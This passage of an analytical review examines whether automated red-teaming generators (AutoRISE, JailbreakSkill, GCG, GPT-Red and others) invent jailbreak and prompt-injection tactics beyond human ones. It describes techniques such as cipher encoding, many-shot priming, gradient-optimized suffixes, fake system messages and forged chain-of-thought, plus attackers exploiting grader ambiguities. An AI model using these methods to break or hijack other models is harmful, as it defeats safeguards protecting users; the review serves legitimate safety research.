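| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Settings and text templates | 83% | 64% | 0.62 |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% | 0.72 |

The first row shows roughly what the nine human techniques can achieve once the agent has found the best mixture. The other two rows show that a generator can do much better from the same seeds, which is strong evidence against the view that the seeds determine what a generator can achieve. The template version nearly matched the unrestricted version's best cycle but could not sustain that performance. Its largest single improvement came from rewriting the general instructions to include advice about the target, rather than from any of the seven techniques it added. The comparison covers only one target, so the size of these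 gaps may differ for others.

Higher success does not mean new tactics, though. *AutoRISE* credits the unrestricted agent with inventing eight "programmatic prompt builders", but describes them as fusing two or more seed techniques into new surface forms. Most imitate an institutional document, such as a peer review, an incident debrief, sworn testimony or a training manual, and one is a general method for combining the others. These inventions are therefore what we have been calling recombinations, mostly made to look official. Making a request look legitimate was already one of the largest families of human tactics in Zymet and colleagues' grouping.

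The agent also changed the program to choose techniques by category of harm and to give each category its own pool of cover stories, 42 in all. The template version could not have made these changes. They improve how the generator searches, but the target sees only the final prompt, and a better rule for choosing between old tactics does not make those tactics new.

The overall score would have given the agent little further incentive to find new tactics, because success makes up 60% of it and novelty only 10%. A prompt counts as novel if its similarity to every prompt the generator produced in the last three cycles is below 0.85. An old tactic can pass this test if the text around it changes or if it returns after a few cycles, so the test is a weaker standard than absence from the seeds.

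### When the seeds stop working

*AutoRISE* reports more interesting evidence from two longer runs with the same nine techniques. In the first, the agent attacked four models with moderate defences, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, for 36 cycles. Three of the original techniques (role-play, hypothetical framing and planting misleading examples in the prompt) produced 90% of the successful attacks. In the second, the agent spent 150 cycles on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which were much harder to break. The original techniques stalled at a 1–2% success rate, and the agent turned to two others that eventually produced 97% of the successes.

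One of these teaches the target an invented cipher inside the prompt and then makes the request in that cipher. The other puts many harmless questions and answers before the request, so that the target continues the pattern of answering. *AutoRISE* calls both structural inventions.

Both methods clearly extend tactics found in the nine seeds, which include encoding tricks and planted examples. They also resemble earlier human attacks. Ciphers were already familiar, and Anil and colleagues had described flooding the prompt with examples as "many-shot jailbreaking", work that Liu and colleagues cited in 2024. The agent's standing instructions also contained a list of attack techniques and hints for frontier models, so it may not have needed to think of either method itself. Although both methods arguably go beyond the seeds, they are not new to the literature.

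Moving away from the original techniques still helped attacks work on new models. The researchers took 200 successful prompts from each run and tried them on models that neither run had targeted. Prompts from the harder run succeeded 44.5% of the time on Grok 4 and 40.5% on Kimi-K2.5, compared with 21% and 23% for prompts from the easier run. Prompts from the easier run did much better on GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the models they had been developed against. The harder run was more informative for a developer who wants to know how well a new model will resist attacks built for other models.

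This result fits poorly with the part of the springboard argument that says early successes give the generator something to build on. Here the agent stayed with its seeds when they succeeded and moved away from them when they failed. The researchers describe this relationship as causal, which is plausible, but there was only one run of each kind, and the two runs also differed in length and targets. Perhaps seeds help most when they work a little, because an agent whose seeds work well has no reason to look further.

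Wen and colleagues build this idea into JailbreakSkill, which creates new material only after its existing material has failed. They took 16 attack methods from papers, code repositories and websites and turned each into a "skill", a file that describes when and how to use the method. The skills fall into three groups: encodings and small changes to the text, requests disguised as code or tables to complete, and changes of context such as role-play or historical framing.

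In the first stage, the system tries these skills on each request in an order that depends on past results. The score for skill j on risk category r is

z̄ⱼᵣ + 0.45 √(log Nᵣ / nⱼᵣ)

where z̄ⱼᵣ is the skill's average score from the judge in that category, nⱼᵣ is the number of times the system has tried it there, and Nᵣ is the total number of attempts in the category. The second term favours skills that the system has rarely tried, so an unlucky start does not rule a skill out.

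In the second stage, the system groups the requests it could not solve by type of risk and looks for patterns in the failures. It then revises or combines existing skills, or writes a new one. It tests the resulting skill on the unsolved requests and keeps any that solves at least one. The system can also use that skill on later categories, so the library gradually moves away from the methods the researchers collected.

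Solving one request is a low bar for a new skill in JailbreakSkill. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, and when AutoRISE repeated its successful prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Some failed attacks would presumably also succeed on a second try. A new skill could therefore be added because it got lucky, or because it repeats an old method that might have worked if tried again.

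The same problem affects the headline improvement on AdvBench. The ASR counts a request as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the second stage gives the unsolved requests more attempts, so the rate cannot fall. Several of the new skills also worked on requests and models outside the runs that produced them, which is better evidence that the skills contain something useful.

None of this shows that the system has gone beyond the tactics in its sources. The original 16 skills already include unfinished code and tables, so the unfinished-document strategy that Wen and colleagues highlight applies the same device to another format. It is new relative to the starting library if we count formats separately, but not if we group tactics by how they work. In this system, "discovery" means that the existing skills did not cover a pattern of failures. This is useful to know, but it doesn't involve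 checking whether a tactic already appears in the literature or in human attempts.

### Whether discoveries accumulate

Someone who favors human seeds could accept all of this and still expect more from longer runs. Each step in a gradual improvement is expected to look small, and human jailbreakers also build on one another's work. The important question is then whether a generator keeps adding tactics that differ from those it already has.

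So far, most of these systems soon find fewer new tactics. Rahman and colleagues report that the number of new tactics levels off early, which they interpret as convergence on a stable set of effective ones. That may be right, but a system that could not generate more tactics would produce the same curve. In the AutoRISE comparison, each new text template made the attacks look more novel for only one or two cycles, and diversity stopped rising however many templates the agent added. The unrestricted version did better for longer, but its ASR peaked in cycle 24 of 30, and the run was too short to show whether it would have kept improving.

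An experiment in *AutoDAN-Turbo* suggests that new strategies come from changing the attacker model rather than the target. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies using Llama-2-7B as the attacker, then let the system continue against seven target models. With the same attacker, the library stayed at 21 strategies whichever model it attacked. With six other attackers, it nearly always grew, reaching between 23 and 35. Some of the growth may consist of new names for old strategies, especially if the summarizer changed along with the attacker.

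If this holds more generally, a stored library helps a generator reuse what its attacker model can already produce, but a longer run with the same attacker will not find many more tactics. The additional tactics come from what another model learned in training, and people also wrote much of that training data. But Llama-2-7B was a weak attacker even in 2024, and a stronger model might work out new tactics from a target's replies instead of recalling old ones.

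## The view that reward, not seeding, produces new attacks

AutoRISE's agent moved away from its human techniques only when they stopped working. People who think reward matters more than seeding see this as typical. In their view, a generator keeps whatever the judge scores highly, wherever the idea came from. They therefore expect it to produce known tactics, with or without seeds, if those tactics score well, and to move to other tactics if they score badly and it can vary its attacks.

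A success score also doesn't depend on what people usually do, so role-play earns the same credit as an equally successful attack that would never occur to a person. Human jailbreakers mostly try things that make sense to them, and language models trained on human text tend to do the same. A search guided only by the score lacks this bias, so it should sometimes find attacks that people would not have tried.

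### Strings that no person would write

The clearest example is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the target model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. After many rounds of swaps, the string is usually gibberish, but it often gets the model to comply with the request.

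The WildTeaming researchers measured how strange these prompts are by their perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the measuring model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among nine equally likely tokens. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports these figures for successful attacks on Vicuna-7B, with the same model doing the measuring:

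| Method | Perplexity | Requests with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 8.65 | 93.1% |
| PAIR | 9.42 | 94.3% |
| AutoDAN | 13.74 | 89.3% |
| GCG | 4,062.57 | 89.9% |

GCG did about as well as the readable methods here, though it managed only 51.6% against Tulu 2, another small open model.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a tactic is new, because a message in an old cipher would score high and a new trick in fluent English might score only 9. The GCG figure does show that people would be very unlikely to write these strings themselves.

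It is harder to say whether such a string is a tactic. It resembles one in that the attack usually fails without it and the same string can help with many requests, which is why Zou and colleagues call their attacks "universal". But we have defined a tactic as a describable device, and nobody can look at one of these strings and explain what it does well enough for a person to write another. We can describe the procedure that produced it, so it is probably sensible to count all such strings as one tactic family. In that case, people invented the family, although the machine found the individual strings. People also chose the optimization target, an agreeing first sentence, which is close to the opening-words tactic in PAIR's instructions.

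Human red-teamers and automated attackers each miss some attacks that the other finds. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that humans often miss unnatural but very effective inputs that a search with access to the target's weights can find. They add that some human strategies do not emerge naturally from automated systems. Examples include spreading an attack over several turns, putting a request in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. This is a remark about earlier work, not a finding from their own experiments, but it counts against the expectation that optimization will cover everything people do.

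GCG needs the target model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Wallace and colleagues also point out that attacks of this type often transfer badly to other models. In much of the later work, researchers instead train a language model to write attacks.

### Reward and the drift penalty

Perez and colleagues (2022) set up red teaming as a loop in which a language model writes prompts and a classifier scores the target's replies. In some of their versions, reinforcement learning used the scores to train the attacker. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the usual objective in a form that makes its side effects easy to see. The attacker should maximize

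E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r(x) is the classifier's average probability that prompt x draws a harmful reply, p is the attacker's distribution over prompts, and p₀ is the distribution of the model it started from. The KL term, which we can call the drift penalty, grows as the attacker moves away from that model, and β sets how much this matters. The best possible attacker under this objective writes each prompt with probability

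p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

So the ideal result of training is the starting model with every prompt's probability scaled up according to its success.

Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of writing a prompt that always works, relative to one that never works, by about 22,000. But if two prompts always work and the starting model was a thousand times as likely to write one as the other, the trained attacker will be too. A strong penalty therefore keeps the attacker close to the text that a model trained on human writing is likely to produce. This makes its attacks more readable and realistic, but also makes it less likely to find tactics unfamiliar to humans.

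Weakening the penalty causes two other problems. First, small differences in success begin to outweigh everything else, which can cause mode collapse. If one prompt works 95% of the time and another works 90%, the better one gains a factor of only 1.65 over the other when β is 0.1, but a factor of 148 when β is 0.01. Second, the reward doesn't include readability, so with a weak penalty the attacker can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

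Real training never reaches this ideal distribution, because the attacker learns only from attacks it has written. When a tactic succeeds early, the attacker uses it more often, which creates more chances for it to succeed again. The attacker receives no reward for tactics it has not yet tried.

### An unseeded attacker that settled on an old tactic

If reward alone were enough to produce new tactics, an attacker rewarded for success but given no seeds should find some. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested almost exactly this setup. The attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, received a harmful request and a statement that it was taking part in an authorized safety evaluation, but no tactics or examples.

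In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, and a judge marked every attack as a success or a failure. The training method, known as GRPO, compares each attack with the other 15 for the same request. Its weight in the update is

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If one attack in 16 succeeds, its weight is nearly 4. If half succeed, each success gets a weight of 1. A rare success therefore gets a strong push, but a group in which everything fails has no effect.

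Tava ran three versions. In one the target also learned, in another it stayed frozen, and in the third it learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved. Diversity here is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, as a share of its value before training. Success is the share of test attacks that worked against the original target.

| Version | Diversity, iteration 12 | Diversity, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 24 |
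|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target learns, slower attacker | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Letting the target learn delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. When the target learned and the attacker trained at full speed, hypothetical framing grew from about 5% of attacks to around 60%. By the end, more than four-fifths of this attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. Fictitious framing was already the largest family of human tactics in Zymet and colleagues' grouping, so this attacker had arrived on its own at a kind of tactic that humans knew well.

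Tava traces the narrowing to the success-only reward, which gave the attacker no incentive to move away from attacks that already worked. In three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates, including the first. In the new runs, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled an earlier failure.

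Each version was run only once. Each update to the target was also small, and a target that learned faster might have pushed the attacker further. The tactic labels were automatic and broad, so a new tactic could have been labelled "hypothetical framing". But the experiment is good evidence that removing the seeds and rewarding success does not by itself produce unfamiliar tactics.

### Paying for variety

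The obvious fix is to reward variety as well as success. Hong and colleagues (2024) did this with curiosity-driven red teaming, which gives the attacker extra reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. The difficulty is deciding which prompts count as different.

Sentence embeddings, a common choice for measuring novelty, mostly pick up the subject of a prompt. When Yun and colleagues tested a novelty bonus based on them, the attacker scored well on embedding distance while its prompts stayed within a few categories of harm. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in prompt injection. It studies two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, whose training includes incentives for varied text. The attackers can satisfy those incentives by changing the wording or adding irrelevant sentences while still overriding the user's instructions in the same way.

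This can make the attacks less useful for training defences. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. He and colleagues then trained the model to resist each set of successful attacks and tested it with three attacks it had not met. When they used reinforcement learning to train the defence, the most successful of the three attacks worked 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. Each test had only 40 tasks, so the smaller gaps could be noise, but PISmith's attacks clearly didn't give twice as much protection, even though there were twice as many successful ones to train on.

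PIPETTE's own attacker earns a bonus for unfamiliar tactics instead of unfamiliar text. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without the details of the task, how it diverts the target. The system turns these explanations into vectors and learns a small dictionary of recurring elements, such as pretending that the current task is finished. A grader model then judges how completely the dictionary explains a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bonus is

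success × (1 − explained)

so an attack earns it only if it works and the dictionary does not already account for it. The system rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker from collecting the bonus by cycling through past tactics.

He and colleagues tested coverage by measuring how well each attacker's accumulated tactics explained ChatInject, a separate set of attacks that imitate chat formatting. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60. This is solid evidence that reward design matters. It is weaker evidence that the attacker invents tactics, because ChatInject is a published attack, and a higher score means that the attacker covered more of what people had already devised. The bonus also compares an attack only with the generator's own earlier attacks.

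The reward can also bring back a limit that the designers removed from the seeds. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards an attacker for spreading its successful multi-turn attacks over more strategies, and reports 1.6 to 2.0 times as many fine-grained strategies as the strongest baseline. But its taxonomy of strategies is fixed during training, so a new tactic has no category of its own, just as an eleventh style would have none in Rainbow Teaming's grid.

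Diversity bonuses can also destabilize training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, reinforcement learning raised average success on the training goals from 34% to 85%, but the successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding a diversity bonus helped in some runs, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

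### Changing the target

Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, gets variety another way, by making old attacks stop working. After each round of attacks, they train the target to refuse the prompts that succeeded, reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its memory. The next attacker has to find different prompts because the easy ones no longer get a reward. The extra training adds about 6% to the running time, and diversity levels off after around five rounds.

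They compared this with several other attackers by safety-training models on each attacker's prompts and counting how often those models then resisted attacks from all the methods. The final column below averages Yun and colleagues' results for nine models not used in the search.

| Attacker that supplied the prompts | Resistance of the model it attacked | Average resistance of nine other models |
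|---|---|---|
| Shown examples of harmful prompts | 49% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned on such examples | 62% | 76% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 89% | 74% |
| GFlowNet | 89% | 77% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99% | 99% |

(A GFlowNet is a training method that aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of chasing the best one.)

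On the model under attack, all the attackers that learned from reward produced much better training data than the two that learned from examples. On other models, that advantage disappeared for every method except Active Attacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have found weaknesses specific to one target, while a changing target seems to have made the results more general. The tests include Active Attacks' own prompts, which favors it.

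The numbers from this experiment are weaker evidence about tactics than they appear, because Yun and colleagues measured diversity by category of harm, such as privacy or hate. The prompts they print are plain questions, with no role-play, encoding or other device, and the example prompts given to the first two attackers came from general collections of harmful prompts, not from sets of human jailbreaks. Active Attacks found more things to ask for. The best evidence on whether the same pressure also produces new ways of asking comes from GPT-Red.

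### GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red's training combines a changing target with many different targets, at a scale that OpenAI compares to the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues do not mention any human attack prompts in its starting material. The training environments are mostly ordinary tasks, such as searching the web or fixing code, with a place where the attacker can insert text.

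In each step of this self-play, the program picks an environment and a defending model, chooses where to place the attack, and sets a goal such as leaking a password. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and see the results before submitting one. If the submission breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker gets a reward if it achieves its goal, the defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes its task, and training updates both models.

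In a smaller controlled run by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as a fake system message that cancels earlier ones, appeared early in the run, and more elaborate ones, such as planted text written to look like the target's own reasoning, appeared only later.

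Supporters of the reward view would predict this pattern. The attacker begins with tricks already present in its starting model, most of them devised by humans, and drops them when they stop earning reward. But Wallace and colleagues describe the order of attacks only qualitatively, without counts of tactics over time, so we can't tell how many distinct tactics appeared or whether new ones were becoming rarer.

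Their failed versions may be more informative than the successful one. When they trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse onto one type of attack. Self-play against a single defender often ended in collapse too, which fits Tava's result. They fixed this by using a population of defenders, each resistant to different attacks. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness.

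To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. They conclude that the attacker found diverse strategies suited to different models. That is plausible, but attacks that all used one tactic, tuned to each model's quirks, could also fail to transfer, so the test does not show how many tactics the attacker found.

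Some of the attacks seem to come more from optimizing for a score than from human habit. In one environment, the target had orders to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Another attack asked for data nested at least 50 levels deep, because language models are bad at counting and tend to lose track of the brackets. A reward based only on success doesn't distinguish the nesting attack, which targets a real weakness of the model, from the request for Chinese, which mostly exploits the grader.

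The rules for refusal jailbreaks, by contrast, favor human-like attacks. The attacker's score rises as the target's answer gets closer to a maximally harmful one, but a filter rejects any attack that does not resemble a plausible user conversation. That filter would presumably reject a GCG string however well it worked, which is reasonable for a company that cares about what real users might send. Another filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation. Because the rules required human-like jailbreaks, GPT-Red's use of them is not evidence that optimization would produce them without that requirement. GPT-Red was also trained less on refusal jailbreaks than on prompt injection.

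Wallace and colleagues do not mention a drift penalty, but they mix in ordinary training tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions. This probably also keeps the attacker's output closer to normal text.

### Does training only reweight what was there?

The most serious objection to the reward view follows from the formula for p*. Training multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a prompt with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, but in practice a reward can only reinforce attacks that have been run. Tava's attacker wrote 36,864 attacks over 24 iterations. If it kept using tactics at its starting model's rates, we would expect a tactic used once in 10,000 attacks to appear about four times, while one used once in ten million would almost certainly never appear.

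Researchers have debated this at length for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where it is easier to test. Their findings are only an analogy for attacks, but a useful one. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with versions trained with reinforcement learning when k is large. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

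Newer results support the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which means the trained model solved more problems with one try and fewer with 64. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

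The replies mostly concern how long the model trains and on what. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who hold that new kinds of task and enough training time let a model discover solutions it could not reach before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also attributes a modest but real gain in reasoning to longer training. This could happen in stages. A first success makes a behaviour common, and a variation that was once far too rare to appear then becomes likely enough to try. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) is consistent with both sides. It finds that a model learns a new action only after the action has succeeded in a certain number of groups of attempts. Researchers can calculate that number before training and change how often groups with a success occur.

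If this also holds for attacks, seeds regain some importance. A human jailbreak in the prompt or the training data makes the attacker use a rare tactic often enough for the reward to reinforce it, which is why Jailbreak-R1 starts with imitation. The survey also reports that learning from a stronger teacher does raise pass@k, presumably because the teacher adds knowledge the model lacked. A collection of human jailbreaks could do the same for an attacker.

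The analogy with mathematics is weaker when the defender also learns, because the attacks that succeed keep changing, while a mathematics problem stays the same during training. GPT-Red also reads the defender's responses within a single attempt, so it can build, step by step, an attack that it would be very unlikely to write in one go. Finally, pass@k measures whether a problem is solved, not how, so an untrained attacker might break the same target as a trained one but use a different tactic.

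The closest thing to a pass@k test for attackers is a comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Wallace and colleagues gave both the same tools and ten data-theft tasks, and ran each three times. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled even as it used more tokens, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. If training had only made GPT-Red quicker at finding attacks that GPT-5.5 could already write, we would expect GPT-5.5 to catch up eventually. It did not within this budget. However, the test had only ten tasks, a larger budget might have changed the result, and GPT-5.5's safety training may have suppressed its attacks.

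Even if reward only reweights what the starting model can already write, training could still turn up tactics that humans have not used. The starting model can write many things that no person has written, and training could raise the frequency of one of them from one attempt in a million to one in ten. To identify such a tactic, researchers would have to sample the starting model heavily to see whether it already produced the tactic, and separately search the record of human attacks to see whether anyone had used it.

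## How a tactic is shown to be new

Whether a tactic already appears in the record of human attacks depends on how specifically we describe it. Nearly every attack is new if we compare exact wording, but hardly any are if we describe them as broadly as "gives the model a false reason to comply". Anyone who claims a tactic is new therefore needs to specify both the level of description and the corpus of human attacks used for comparison.

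A competition from late 2025 shows how much the level matters. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, asked people to hide instructions in the emails, web pages and code files that an AI agent reads during a task. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

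### From 150,000 tags to 27 strategies

To find out which strategies people had used, the researchers had a language model tag each attack with up to eight strategies and describe each one. This produced more than 150,000 tags. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The model then wrote a name and description for each cluster based on ten random tags from it. A stronger model condensed these into a short list. The researchers checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

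So the same attacks can be counted as 150,000 tactics, 1,000, or 27, depending on how they are grouped, and none of these is the true number. Analysts normally choose the number of clusters in k-means, and the list of 27 was kept short to make it easier to use.

The short list is also likely to miss rare tactics. K-means assigns every tag to the nearest cluster, even a tag that appears only once. The average cluster held about 150 tags and the model was given only ten of them, so a one-off tag in such a cluster had roughly a 7% chance of being included. The 27 strategies describe common tactics well, but a tactic's absence from the list is weak evidence that nobody tried it.

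To show that a tactic is new, a researcher would have to search the tags or the attacks themselves, and few people can. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes, and gave each AI company the attacks on its own models. They released only 95 attacks to the public.

At the other extreme, some of the 27 strategies are so broad that they would match almost anything. "Argue Valid Justification" covers any claim that there is a legitimate reason for the harmful action, and the researchers found it in 138,511 attempts, about half the total. An excuse invented by a generator would match this strategy even if no person had ever used that excuse.

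### Scoring novelty

Researchers can make the comparison more precise with a novelty score. For a tactic t and a corpus H of human tactics,

novelty(t) = 1 − max sim(t, h), over all h in H

where sim is usually the cosine similarity between two embeddings. A score of 0 means that the corpus contains an exact match, and a higher score means that even the closest human tactic is quite different. The formula uses the highest similarity, not the average, because one person who used the tactic is enough to show that it is not new. This also means that a tactic's score can only fall as the corpus grows, so we can't compare scores from corpora of different sizes.

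Researchers then need a similarity threshold below which they call a tactic new, and there is no standard one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, used the same embedding model as Dziemian and colleagues to find near-copies of successful attacks. It linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.9, while Dziemian and colleagues linked them above 0.8. A generated attack with a similarity of 0.85 to its closest human match would therefore be new under the 0.9 threshold and a variant under the 0.8 threshold. Neither group chose its threshold to detect new tactics, so neither number is a good default.

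It would be better to set the threshold by comparing different people's attacks. A researcher could remove one participant from the corpus, score that person's attacks against everyone else's, repeat this for every participant, and choose a threshold that only 5% of human attacks exceed. Removing whole participants is important because people reuse their own work. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across at least three scenarios with small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. If the researcher removed only one attack at a time, most would match another by the same person, and the threshold would be too low.

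The choice of embedding probably matters more than the threshold. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether embeddings place attacks built in the same way close together. They labelled the techniques in 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks, then clustered the templates' embeddings without using the labels. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Dziemian and colleagues had used to group their tags, scored 0.26. Another model scored 0.36, and 0.51 when instructed to represent how a prompt is built instead of what it asks for.

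Within a single benchmark, the best version grouped attacks by technique quite well. Two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. It did much worse across benchmarks, where two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for two picked at random. Each benchmark's wording therefore still affected the clusters.

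Generators have their own way of writing, which can distort measurements of their novelty. An old tactic could score as new against a human corpus because no person phrases it the way the generator does. A new tactic could also be missed if its wording is close to that of old attacks on the same subject. Dziemian and colleagues embedded descriptions of strategies instead of the attacks themselves, which probably helps because one model wrote all the descriptions in the same style.

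But then the result depends on the model that writes the descriptions. Damianakis and Psounis had a model choose techniques from a fixed list and quote the words that showed each one. On a sample of 300 attacks, its choices agreed well with the first author's, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and wrong labels. However, a labeller with a fixed list tends to give an unfamiliar tactic the nearest familiar label, which hides new tactics. A labeller that can write its own tags may instead give an old tactic a new name. Dziemian and colleagues used free tags and do not report an error rate.

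If new tactics are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false discoveries than real ones. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 attacks, five of which use a tactic no person has used, and the labeller wrongly marks 2% of the rest as unmatched. The researcher would have about 25 unmatched attacks, about 20 of them mistakes. That is few enough to read by hand.

### How many unmatched tactics to expect

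No corpus of human jailbreaks contains everything people might try, so some new human attacks would also fail to match anything in it. Before we conclude that a generator has found a tactic humans have not used, we need to know how often attacks from another group of people would fail to match.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting species and words, gives an answer. If a corpus has N mentions of tactics and n₁ of them belong to clusters that appear only once, then

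chance that the next mention is unseen ≈ n₁ / N

Every tactic that appears only once was new when it appeared, so the share of such tactics indicates how often new tactics still turn up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human corpus has 10,000 mentions and 300 of them are the only mention in their cluster. The chance that the next human mention matches nothing in the corpus is then about 3%, so we would expect 1.2 unmatched mentions in another 40 from the same people. Suppose a generator also produces 40 tactics, and two of them are unmatched. Another 40 human mentions would include two or more unmatched ones about a third of the time, so the generator's two are weak evidence that it finds tactics humans have not used. Three or more would happen about 12% of the time and four or more about 3%, so four would be the lowest count worth taking seriously.

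The calculation treats each mention as an independent draw, but human attacks are not independent. In the Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If one of them had an unusual idea and tried it 30 times, its cluster would count as seen 30 times instead of once, although only one person had thought of it. The estimate would then be too low, and a generator's unmatched tactics would look like stronger evidence of novelty than they are. Counting participants instead of mentions would mostly fix this. Generators also repeat themselves, so 40 attacks from a generator that keeps using the same trick are closer to one draw than to 40.

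The estimate also depends on how finely we divide tactics. The rarest of the 27 strategies appeared in 1,152 attempts, so at that level the estimated chance of an unseen tactic is zero. If we counted every differently worded tag as a separate tactic, the estimate would be close to 100%. The clusters fall between these two levels, but Dziemian and colleagues do not say how many clusters appeared only once, so we can't calculate the estimate for them.

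The WildTeaming chat logs had 105,438 mentions in 5,688 clusters. Even if every cluster had appeared only once, the estimated share of new mentions that match no existing cluster would be 5.4%. Forty new mentions from the same kind of user would then include, on average, at most about two unmatched ones.

### The fake chain-of-thought attack

All of these problems apply to GPT-Red's most prominent discovery, an attack that disguises planted text as the target's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

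Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied why this works in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They had one model forge reasoning that justified complying, written in the target model's style, and added it to 313 harmful requests. Standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time on the six models they tested, while the forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications did almost as well as plausible ones, but when the researchers kept the argument and removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the attack works by confusing the model about who is speaking rather than by persuading it, so it makes sense to treat it as a different tactic from giving a false justification.

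Wallace and colleagues cite this paper as the concurrent work beside their claim that GPT-Red's attack was "independently novel". Ye and colleagues also call their version novel, although they list two papers from 2025 among earlier attacks on models' reasoning. The human record goes back further than either claim suggests:

| Date | Record of the tactic |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Participants in the earlier Gray Swan competition use "faux reasoning" often enough for it to be listed among the most common strategies |
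| 2025 | Ye and Cui win a red-teaming contest on an OpenAI model with forged reasoning |
| Late 2025 | Participants in the later Gray Swan competition use it in 13,878 attempts |
| March 2026 | Ye and colleagues publish their paper |
| No date given | GPT-Red, or an earlier attacker in the same project, discovers it |

Tom's Hardware reported that the entry won the contest. Another contestant, ndurner, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the entry added made-up deliberations about an invented policy to the prompt. GPT-Red's showcase attack also cites a policy that does not exist, so the two attacks match even when described in fairly fine detail.

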